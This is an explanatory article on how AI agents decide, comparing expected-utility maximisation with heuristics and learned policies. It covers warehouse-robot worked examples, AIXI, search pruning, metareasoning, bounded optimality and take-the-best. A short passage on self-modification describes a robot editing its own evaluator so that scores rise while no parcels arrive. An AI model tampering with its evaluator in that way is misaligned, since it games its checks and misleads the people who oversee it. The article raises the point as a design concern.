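# Heuristic and learned problem solving compared with explicit expected-utility maximisation in AI design

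## Two ways for a machine to decide

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as a chess program or a robot that carries parcels. Its designers have to decide how it will choose actions based on what it observes. One method is expected-utility maximisation, in which the agent predicts the outcomes of each available action, scores them with a utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers) and takes the action that scores best on average. The other method is to follow heuristics, or rules of thumb, without scoring outcomes. People write these heuristics, copy them from biology or produce them by training a neural network.

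The scoring method came to AI from economics. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer that person is. His example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, was a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper cannot, so the same sums of money must have different values for them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, and Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, calls it the foundation of both economics and modern data-based AI. Naudé also reports the main objection to it, Herbert Simon's 1955 argument that real decision makers have limited knowledge and ability. Decision making under limits on time, memory, knowledge or accuracy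 is called bounded rationality, and heuristics are a common way to cope with those limits.

### Utility and expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action and *o* ranges over the possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret P(o | a) in odd cases where a choice is evidence of something it does not cause, but this does not affect the examples below.

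Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, not necessarily of pleasure or money. In a machine, a programmer or a training process sets the utilities. Ranking the outcomes is not enough, because the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can change which option has the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0 and staying dry without an umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which option is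 best.

### The warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the shelves to a packing bench. The short route takes 10 minutes, but there is a 20% chance that a pallet is standing in the aisle, and then the robot loses another 30. The long route always takes 14 minutes. Let the utility of a trip be minus the number of minutes it takes. Then

EU(short) = 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −16

EU(long) = −14

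An explicit maximiser is a system that represents outcomes and utilities internally and picks the action with the highest expected utility it can find. Such a robot takes the long route. A robot with the rule "take the shortest route" heads for the short aisle and loses two minutes a trip on average. (A textbook section called *One-Off Decisions* has a nastier version, in which a delivery robot might slip and fall down the stairs and can go the long way round, or put on heavy pads, or both.)

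Now someone tidies the warehouse and the chance of a blockage drops to 5%. The short route averages 11.5 minutes, and the maximiser switches to it. It switches as soon as its estimate of the chance falls below 4 in 30, or about 13%, where the two routes tie. The shortest-route rule hasn't changed, but it now picks the better route. A more cautious rule, "avoid any route where you have met a blockage", does badly here. At 5% a robot will meet its first blockage after twenty trips on average, and it will then take the long route, which is two and a half minutes slower on average, until someone or something edits the rule.

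| Chance of a blockage | Short route, average | Long route | Explicit maximiser | "Take the shortest route" | "Avoid any route where you have met a blockage" (after the first one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 min | 14 min | long | short | long |
| 5% | 11.5 min | 14 min | short | short | long |

But the maximiser switches only if its estimate changes, and a robot that always goes the long way learns nothing new about the short aisle, so it could keep using the 20% figure for years. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* addresses this by giving a learning agent a "problem generator", a component that proposes actions which look poor on present knowledge but might lead to something better. Without that, or reports from other robots, the maximiser will keep going the long way, just as a robot following the cautious rule would.

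### Heuristics and policies

A heuristic is a rule that selects an action or guides a search using limited information, with no guarantee of the best result. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) defined it as a piece of knowledge that can suggest plausible actions to follow or implausible ones to avoid. He called heuristics "compiled hindsight" and explained that they work because the world is mostly continuous, so what helped in one situation tends to help in similar ones. This also explains why they fail. If conditions change abruptly, a rule drawn from the past may never be valid, and if they change fast, it may go out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the effort of forming it.

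A learned heuristic is one that training produced in a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and that nobody wrote down.

A policy is the mapping from what a system has observed to what it does. Every agent has one, however it works internally. In principle, a designer could write the policy as a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), an earlier edition of the chapter mentioned above, puts the size of such a table for chess at about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, which nobody could build or store. Any practical agent therefore needs a compact program that produces actions on demand. Such a program can calculate expected utilities or apply a set of heuristics, and the two methods can produce the same policy.

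### Where the designer's purpose sits

The warehouse's managers want parcels at the bench quickly. An explicit maximiser represents that aim as a function, which it uses every time it chooses. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a utility function as an internal version of the outside measure by which people judge the agent, and adds that maximising the function is rational by that measure if the two agree. If the programmer scored only minutes and the managers also cared about dented shelving, the robot will dent the shelving any number of times to save a minute.

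An engineer who wants a machine to save time might give it the rule "take the shortest route", which records the engineer's conclusion but not the reason for it. In Russell and Norvig's words, "the designer has precomputed the correct action for various cases". Somebody who reads the rule a year later cannot tell whether it was meant to save time or battery charge. Russell and Norvig use the example of an automated taxi. A reflex taxi brakes when it detects brake lights ahead. A taxi that reasons from a goal predicts that the car in front will slow down, and brakes to avoid hitting it. When it starts to rain, correcting the reasoning taxi's estimate of how well its brakes work changes all the relevant behaviour, whereas the reflex taxi needs many new rules.

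A trained system's purpose is specified in yet another place, the training program. Suppose the engineers train a neural network by rewarding quick deliveries. The training program uses the reward function to adjust the network's weights, and the finished network can run without it. Naudé lists reward functions and loss functions (scores that training is designed to lower) among AI's equivalents of utility functions. That is a fair description of training, which does optimise something, but the trained network may not calculate utilities when it acts. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside the network or testing it in unfamiliar conditions.

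### Explicit and as-if maximisers

An as-if maximiser is a system that chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, whether or not it computes one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*.

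The theorem concerns an agent's choices, not the mechanism that produces them. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out that results of this type show only that the agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, which doesn't rule out representing it in another way. She adds that the theory could be a good standard for judging decisions but a bad procedure for making them, if most agents are poor at working out expected utilities and do better with simple heuristics. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, argues that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose given an agent's beliefs and desires, but not how to arrive at those choices. Because calculation itself takes time and effort, habits and heuristics may be efficient ways to maximise expected utility.

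The smallest example is the vacuum-cleaning agent in *Intelligent Agents*. Its world has two squares, and its program has three lines: if the current square is dirty, suck; if it is the left square, go right; if it is the right square, go left. The chapter counts this agent as rational, though its program contains no utility function.

In the warehouse example, a simple rule can match an explicit maximiser more closely. Suppose all the robots share a log of trips down the short aisle, and an engineer programs one robot to take the long route if more than two of the last fifteen logged trips met a blockage. The two routes are equally good when the chance of a blockage is exactly two in fifteen. A robot that estimates this chance from the same fifteen entries and explicitly maximises expected utility will therefore make the same choice every time, except possibly when exactly two trips were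 blocked. Nobody could tell from watching the two robots which one was following the rule.

Then the managers hire a person to clear the aisle, so a blockage adds 10 minutes to a trip instead of 30. The two routes now take the same average time if the chance of a blockage is 40%. Suppose the log shows four blockages in fifteen trips. The short route then averages under 13 minutes, and the maximiser takes it once it has the new figure for the delay. The other robot keeps taking the long route, because its rule contains the number two but not how that number was derived. An observer who had concluded from the earlier record that this robot was "trying to save time" would now predict its behaviour wrongly.

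Conversely, an explicit maximiser that cuts its calculations short or makes errors in them may choose so inconsistently that no single utility function fits its choices. Some theorists argue that capable agents come under pressure to be consistent, but others dispute this.

### A range of designs

Russell and Norvig divided agents into four kinds. Simple reflex agents react to the current observation. A second kind adds a memory of things it cannot currently observe. Goal-based agents look for actions that reach a target, and utility-based agents compare outcomes by how desirable they are. Using utilities instead of goals matters when goals conflict, as speed and safety do, or when no goal is certain to be achieved. It is not always necessary, because a designer can sometimes translate a utility function into a set of goals that lead to identical decisions, as Russell and Norvig note.

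Even a division into four kinds may be too simple. *Agent Design Space*, a section of another textbook, describes agents by ten dimensions, including how far ahead an agent plans, whether it learns its knowledge or starts with it, and whether its reasoning takes account of its limited computing power. Parts of the same machine can differ on these dimensions. In the section's example of a delivery robot, the module that keeps the robot upright works on the assumption that it will run forever, while the coffee-delivery task ends whenever the coffee arrives.

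A realistic warehouse robot would mix the two approaches. It might choose a route by comparing expected minutes, stop by reflex when a person steps out, and use a trained network to recognise pallets. Even the route calculation would rely on heuristics to decide which outcomes to list (pallets, but probably not earthquakes) and how far ahead to look. *Bounded Rationality* mentions two common devices: counting only the next few states of the world, and adding a separate process that spends more effort on precision when a lot is at stake. For most machines, it therefore makes more sense to ask how a particular decision was made than to classify the whole machine as one type.

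### Systems that change themselves

Self-modification is when a system changes its own rules, code, weights or goals. Ordinary learning is a mild form of it. *Intelligent Agents* describes a learning agent in which one component chooses actions and another, the learning element, modifies that component in response to feedback. For example, if an agent driving a taxi swings left across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the learning element adds a rule against doing that again. The chapter allows for learning mechanisms that improve every part of the agent. By 1982, Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that produced new heuristics for itself, including heuristics about heuristics.

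The warehouse robot could change one of its rules, for instance by replacing "avoid any route where you have met a blockage" with the two-in-fifteen test. It could also rewrite its route-search code or retrain the weights of the network that recognises pallets. Or it could change its goal, so that its utility function scores battery charge instead of minutes.

The robot might also change its evaluator, which is the part of a system, or the test outside it, that scores results and proposed changes. This is awkward because the evaluator would normally catch a bad change. If the robot's evaluator starts to count a parcel as delivered when it leaves the shelf, scores go up while the packing bench stays empty. *Intelligent Agents* insists that the standard of performance be fixed and that designers think of it as outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to fit its own behaviour.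 Drawing the standard outside the agent in a diagram does not meet this requirement if the robot can overwrite the file that holds the standard.

A machine's purpose can change in different ways under the two designs. In an explicit maximiser, one edit to the utility function redirects every later choice, but an inspector knows which line to monitor. Edits to heuristics are usually local and look harmless individually, but a few hundred of them could leave the machine pursuing a different purpose that isn't written anywhere in its code.

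Once a system can change how it decides, can people still predict what it will do, correct it and keep it to the purpose they gave it? Is that easier when the purpose is contained in a single function or spread across many rules or weights?

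## What it takes to compute expected utility

An explicit maximiser must model the current state and predict outcomes from that model before it can score them. The warehouse robot needed only two lines of arithmetic because it had two routes and one uncertain fact to consider. In larger problems, modelling and prediction can require more memory or time than any computer has, and designers then use heuristics within the calculation.

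### Storing the model

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates how much a robot would have to store to track only 50 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether an aisle is clear. These facts have 2<sup>50</sup> possible combinations, about 1.13 quadrillion. In general, the probability of a combination can't be derived from the probabilities of its parts, nor its utility from their utilities, so the robot must store a probability and a utility for every combination. That is about 2.25 quadrillion numbers, and a single sensor reading can change a large share of them.

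Designers shrink the model by making assumptions. If the robot's utility depends on only 20 of the 50 facts, and each fact adds a separate amount to the total, 40 numbers are enough for the utilities. Independence assumptions likewise reduce the number of probabilities needed. Warm weather makes an open window and people in the street both more likely, but once the robot knows that it is warm, the open window may be no further evidence that people are in the street. Such assumptions are often slightly false. A robot that subtracts separate amounts for lost minutes and dented shelves cannot represent the preferences of a manager who would accept either but not both.

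### Sequences of actions

Most tasks take several actions, and the value of an early action depends on what the agent can do later. Suppose the robot would meet the pallet four minutes into the short route, and that it can now turn back instead of having to wait. Waiting takes 36 minutes from that point, made up of the 30-minute delay and the remaining six minutes of driving. Turning back takes 18 minutes, four to return and 14 for the long route, so the robot should turn back. The short route then averages 4 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 12.4 minutes, which is faster than the long route's 14. Without the option of turning back, the short route averaged 16 minutes, so the long route was the better choice.

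This calculation starts from the later choice and works backwards. The Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s, puts the method in general form:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\,u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here *s* is the current state and *a* is an action. The immediate utility of taking *a* in *s* is u(s,a), which is −4 for the drive to the place where the pallet might be. P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the next state is *s′*, and V(s′) is the total utility the agent can expect from *s′* onwards if it always chooses best. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less when it is below 1 (in the robot's case it is 1). The symbol max means that the agent takes the action that makes the bracket largest, and that largest value is V(s). Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives a related version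 for an agent whose policy is already fixed. It has no max because it evaluates that policy instead of looking for a better one.

The equation relies on the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. With 100 possible states there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories ten states long. Under the Markov assumption, and leaving actions aside, a designer can describe them all with 100 starting probabilities and nine tables of 100 by 100, which makes 90,100 numbers. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the total at 990,100, but the saving is enormous on either count.)

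The Markov assumption also saves time, because the agent can work out V for every state at the last step, then for every state at the step before, and so on. With 100 states and 30 actions, each step takes about 300,000 multiplications, so planning ten steps ahead takes three million, which a computer can do in a few thousandths of a second. But the agent must go through every state, and the robot with 50 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>50</sup> of them. If the past matters, a designer can always restore the Markov assumption by treating each whole history as a state, but as Icard notes, this makes the number of states much larger. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite proofs that when the agent cannot observe the full state, planning is in general undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

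### AIXI, the limiting case

Suppose computation were free. Leike and Hutter observe that exhaustive search would then play perfect chess, but that driving a car or babysitting a nephew would still be difficult. Chess comes with a complete model of its own little world and driving doesn't. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proposes a way to fill that gap. His agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Hutter's definition fits on one line, as he emphasised in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012):

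$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The current step is *k* and the last is *m*. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number that serves as utility. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be generating the agent's world, and *U* is the universal computer that runs it, not a utility function. The last sum covers every program whose output matches both what the agent has observed so far and the future it is considering. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The alternating maxima and sums are Bellman's recursion written out in full, in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over what could follow, and chooses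 again.

No computer can evaluate this formula. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them.

Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated. They are "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep improving its answer until it reaches the right one, although nobody can tell when that has happened. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the standard version isn't. One obstacle is that it is hard to establish when two actions have exactly the same value, even though either would then do. The other is that, for an agent with an infinite future, the standard definition of value assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent by accepting any action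 within a small margin of the best and defining value recursively.

A limit-computable agent can still be too slow to be practical. Hutter also constructed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps. Its computation time is on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup>. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary text encoding, and *t* is one step, a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper bound of a mathematical measure of intelligence, but calls the computable algorithms in this family impractical.

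### How fast the search grows

Engineers usually give a machine a reasonable model and a list of actions, and have it search through sequences of those actions rather than consider every possible world. If the machine has 30 options at each step, each with one certain result, and can check a billion sequences a second, it needs about a week to check every ten-step sequence.

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Time at a billion a second |
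|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 0.7 seconds |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | nearly 7 days |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | about 17 years |

Uncertainty increases the computation required. If each action has two possible results, there are 60 branches at every step instead of 30, and searching ten steps ahead takes about 19 years. Faster hardware helps very little. Even without this uncertainty, a machine 30 times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

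Some problems are too large to search exhaustively even at a single step. *Deadlines and AI theory*, a forum post, considers an invention with 1,000 design variables, each with ten possible values. It argues that because there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible designs, an AI of any size would need heuristics just to come up with candidates. The argument holds for blind search, but some problems have a structure that lets an exact method find the best design without listing them all. If each variable contributes separately to the score, for instance, the machine can choose the best value of each in turn, which takes 10,000 evaluations.

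### Ways to search less

Pruning means dropping branches that cannot lead to a better result. Once the robot has found a 14-minute route, it can abandon any partial route that has already taken 14 minutes without missing a faster one, because driving further cannot reduce the time. In two-player games, alpha-beta pruning applies a similar idea. Once the program finds an opponent's reply that makes a move worse than one it already has, it ignores the other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, a ten-step search with 30 options at each step shrinks from 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> final positions to about 49 million, which takes a twentieth of a second. Examining the worst moves first saves nothing, so chess programs order the moves with heuristics such as "try captures first". These heuristics affect only how long the search takes. Some programs also discard moves that merely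 look bad, and then a poor heuristic can change the move they play.

Sampling estimates an average from random trial runs. In the robot's original problem, there is a 20% chance of a blockage and no turning back, so a trip on the short route takes 10 or 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. An average over 100 simulated trips is typically off by 1.2 minutes, and over 10,000 trips by 0.12. The routes differ by two minutes on average, so 100 simulations will usually identify the better one. The error depends on how much the results vary, not on the number of possible outcomes, so sampling suits problems with too many outcomes to list. However, it can easily miss rare disasters. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a serious accident, 99% of batches of 100 simulations will contain no accident. The heuristic part is deciding how many runs to make, and whether to simulate accidents more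 often than they happen and correct for it afterwards.

With a depth limit, the program stops searching after a few steps and estimates the value of the state it has reached, using this estimate in place of the true V(s′) in the Bellman equation. A simple chess program might count nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. This heuristic directly affects which move the program chooses. If the search ends with its queen taking a pawn, the program counts a gain of one point, even if the opponent would take the queen on the next move.

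### Search guided by a trained network

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its heuristics. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi or go and had it play against itself. For any position, its neural network produces a probability for each legal move, indicating how promising the move looks, and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero then builds a search tree by running many simulations. At each position *s* already in the tree, a simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of

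$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the average result of simulations that played *a* in *s*. P(s,a) is the probability the network gives the move, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts how often *a* was played there, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. An untried move with a high P(s,a) gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the search tries the move, so the search keeps choosing it only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the outcome instead of playing out the rest of the game. In competition, AlphaZero then plays the move that its simulations chose most often.

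Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the final result of each game. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better training examples. In chess, AlphaZero won the matches that DeepMind reported against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while Stockfish examined tens of millions.

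AlphaZero used the exact rules of each game to predict the result of a move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own model to use in the search. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and go, and learned to play Atari video games. Its predictions, move probabilities and value estimates are all learned approximations, so an error in any of them can cause the search to pick a worse move.

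AlphaProof, a later system in the same line, searches for mathematical proofs. DeepMind published its account in 2025. Each action is a step in a formal proof, and a trained network suggests steps and estimates how promising the unfinished proof is. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate program checks every step exactly, so poor suggestions from the network can waste days of searching but cannot lead to a false proof being accepted.

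All three systems compare estimated results and choose accordingly, so it is fair to call them explicit maximisers, but without the heuristics in their networks they would be back to the times in the table. (Whether a trained network can also carry out a search internally, with no search program around it, is a separate matter.)

### Deciding how long to think

A program with a search method still needs a way to decide when to stop searching. Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, treats each reasoning step as an action with a value to be weighed against the time and computation it uses.

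Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 5 or 13. B averages 9, so an agent that has to choose now takes A and gets 10. If it first finds out what B is worth, it takes B when the answer is 13 and A when the answer is 5, and averages (13 + 10) / 2 = 11.5. Finding out is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1.5. Icard gives the general formula:

$$\text{value of computation} = \big(U(\pi) - U(\delta)\big) - C(\pi)$$

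The default δ is what the agent would do without further thought, and U(δ) is its expected utility. U(π) is the expected utility after the extra thinking π, and C(π) is the utility lost by doing that thinking. In the example, the net gain from thinking is U(π) − U(δ) − C(π) = 11.5 − 10 − C(π).

Thinking has value only if it could change the choice. If B were worth either 5 or 9, finding out which would have no value, because A is better in both cases. Thinking is also worth less when it is unreliable. If the investigation of B gives the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable answer means that B is worth 11.4 on average, and the expected result rises only to 10.7. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, the agent should stick with A whatever the answer, so the investigation has no value even if it takes no time or computation.

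Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a practical method for search programs around 1990. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) explains that the method does part of the metareasoning in advance, so that a running system can quickly estimate how a computation would affect what it intends to do. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem partly by valuing each computation as if the agent would act straight after it. This is itself a heuristic, and it fails when two computations are useful only together. Suppose A is worth 10 and B averages 7, and two independent checks are each equally likely to raise or lower B's value by 2. One favourable check raises B only to 9, so a single check looks worthless. Two favourable checks raise B to 11, which is 1 more than A. That happens a quarter of the time, so the pair of checks is worth 0.25, but an agent that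 values them one at a time won't run either.

### The regress objection and bounded optimality

Calculating that the investigation was worth 1.5 also took thought. If the agent first had to work out whether that calculation was worth making, it would also have to work out whether to do that, and so on without end. Icard reports that many people have concluded from this regress that agents with limited resources must give up optimising altogether. Russell and Subramanian add that, in practice, finding the best way to think about a problem is often harder than solving the problem itself.

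Their answer is to optimise the program instead of each separate decision. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{\,l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

*M* is the machine, 𝓛<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility that results when the machine runs program *l* in those environments. Thinking time needs no separate term, because a slow program loses utility by acting late. The designer uses the utility function to compare programs, so the chosen program can run without containing a utility function or doing any metareasoning, which avoids the regress of reasoning about how much to reason.

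A chess program that searches every line to the end will eventually pick the right move, but Russell and Subramanian say it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. It loses on time under tournament rules, so it cannot be bounded-optimal. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify which.

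They could identify the best program for a simpler task, in which a machine reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. The machine has several neural networks, and the more accurate ones take longer. If the time between letters is fixed and known, the best program runs the single most accurate network that can finish in time. If the time varies, it can be better to run a quick network first and then slower ones, so that some answer is always ready. In their simulations, at about six letters a minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

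A small example shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a procedure. Suppose one procedure takes seven seconds and yields a utility of 0.7 if it finishes before the deadline, and another takes five seconds and yields 0.5. Either yields nothing if it doesn't finish, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The seven-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected utility is 0.21, while the five-second one has a 50% chance and an expected utility of 0.25.

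Bounded optimality answers the regress objection, since the running agent no longer has to justify its own thinking, but someone still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian concede that they handled only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs. They therefore also propose a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if some fixed increase in the machine's speed or memory would let it match any rival on hard problems. Their method also assumes that the designer can describe the environments in advance. If those change, the best program may change too, and an agent that can rewrite itself has to work out again which program is best while it is running.

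### Resource rationality

Icard develops this approach under the name resource rationality, and applies it to people and animals as well as machines. He scores a program π by how well it does the task minus what running it costs:

$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

The resource term C(π) can include time, memory and energy, and in principle it measures what the same resources could have achieved elsewhere. The higher a program's score, the more resource rational it is, so a program can do well without being the best possible. A theorist who does not know C(π) in detail can leave it out and compare only the feasible programs.

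Icard stresses that this is an assessment from outside, so the agent need not know the formula or try to maximise it, and sometimes it does best not to deliberate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a related point, that only agents with limits have any reason to think before they act. An ideal agent is already certain of everything its evidence implies, so if calculating takes any time or effort, stopping to calculate is worse than simply taking the better option.

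Critics object that finding the resource-optimal program is often as hard as solving the original task, and that this limits evolution as well as individual learners. Icard accepts that even theorists cannot find the optimum in complicated settings. His framework also depends heavily on how the theorist describes the task and the penalties for using resources, and with enough freedom to choose the penalties, almost any behaviour could look sensible. He replies that researchers usually measure something definite, such as time or energy, and convert it into utility at one fixed rate for all programs, which limits how far they can adjust the penalties to fit the behaviour.

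This lets an engineer score a program that calculates expected utilities and a program that follows a simple rule on the same scale. Psychologists have found that simple rules sometimes predict better than elaborate methods, and Icard points out that such findings amount to claims that one program has a higher value than another. The rule can score higher because it needs less computation, even when the calculation would have made the better choice.

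## Rules written by people and designs taken from biology

Some simple rules also predict better than a full calculation, even when computing time is not a constraint. Engineers have taken rules from how people decide, from interviews with experts and from animals. Most of the resulting machines run without a utility function, though their builders usually use some kind of score during development.

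### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon proposed that people "satisfice" instead of maximising. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe the rule. A person looking for a house decides how good it has to be, takes the first one that meets this aspiration level, and stops searching. (The word is Northumbrian for "satisfy". Simon also used it loosely, for anything that isn't optimising.)

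Suppose a robot needs a shelf space for a parcel and inspects spaces one at a time. Each space is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 for convenience, and each inspection takes time worth two points.

| Aspiration level | Spaces inspected, on average | Average score of the space taken | Score minus the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

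No other level does better than 80. A robot that has found a space worth 80 has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one on its next look, and the better one is worth ten points more on average, so the average gain from looking is two points, the same as the two points lost by looking. An explicit maximiser with the same figures would behave the same way as this satisficer. But if the shelves fill up until no space scores above 70, a robot with a fixed level of 80 will search forever. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that the level can change with experience. For instance, the robot might lower it by five points after every ten failures, without ever estimating how the scores are spread.

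A satisficer still scores each option it sees. It does without a complete list of options, and without comparing them.

### Take-the-best

In 1996 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published a rule that doesn't add up a score for anything. They called it take-the-best. It predicts which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people, using yes-or-no facts called cues. The validity of a cue is the share of past pairs it got right, counting only pairs in which one thing had the cue and the other didn't. The rule has three steps:

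1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If it separates the two options, choose the one it favours and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go to the next cue. If no cues are left, guess.

Say a robot has to predict which of two aisles will be blocked this morning, and every cue in the table makes a blockage more likely.

| Cue | Validity | Aisle A | Aisle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery due today | 90% | no | no |
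| Blocked yesterday | 80% | yes | no |
| Next to the loading door | 70% | no | yes |
| Narrow | 65% | no | yes |

The first cue doesn't distinguish between the aisles, but the second favours A, so the robot picks A. It never checks the last two cues, both of which favour B.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how the cues are related. A validity of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 that A is the blocked aisle. If the last two cues are independent evidence, their odds multiply (7/3 × 13/7) to about 4.3 to 1 for B, so B is a slightly better guess. But if the narrow aisles are the ones by the loading door, the two cues amount to the same evidence, the odds for B are only about 2.3 to 1, and A is the better guess. To tell these situations apart, the robot would have to learn from past data how the cues overlap, and it may not have enough data to do that reliably.

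### Why ignoring information can help

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this in 1999. Their contest, which Collins describes in *Model complexity*, covered 20 real data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates and fish fertility. According to Exploring Economics, the cues for dropout rates included the share of low-income students and their test scores. Each method learned from part of a data set and predicted pairs from the rest. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives each cue the weight that best fits the known data. Equal weighting just counts the cues on each side.

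| Method | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weighting | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Guessing would get 50%. Regression fitted the known data best and predicted the new data worst.

Statisticians explain results like this by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

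Bias is how far off the method's predictions would be on average across many different samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

Suppose trips on a new route take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes. One robot uses a fixed estimate of 10 minutes for every route. Its estimate is always two minutes off, and that error is all bias. Another robot averages the trips it has logged. Its estimate has no bias, but after four trips it is typically off by three minutes, because 6/√4 = 3. The fixed estimate does better with fewer than nine trips. The two are equally accurate at nine, and after 36 the average is typically off by only one minute.

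Regression has the same problem as the robot that has logged four trips. It has to estimate a weight for every cue, and when cues overlap, a few unusual cases can shift several weights at once. Take-the-best only has to rank the cues. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) give the example of a shop that uses a "hiatus rule", treating any customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive. The rule is probably quite biased, but the shop has to estimate only one number. They think researchers worry too much about bias and forget variance, and call this the "bias bias".

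Take-the-best beat regression only narrowly in 1999, and the conditions favoured simple rules. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, notes that only three of the 20 data sets had more than 30 examples to learn from. The tests also reduced numbers to yes or no, so regression could not distinguish a slightly poor school from a very poor one. With the full numbers, take-the-best and regression tied at 76%. But Collins adds that the data came from fairly stable settings, which probably helped regression.

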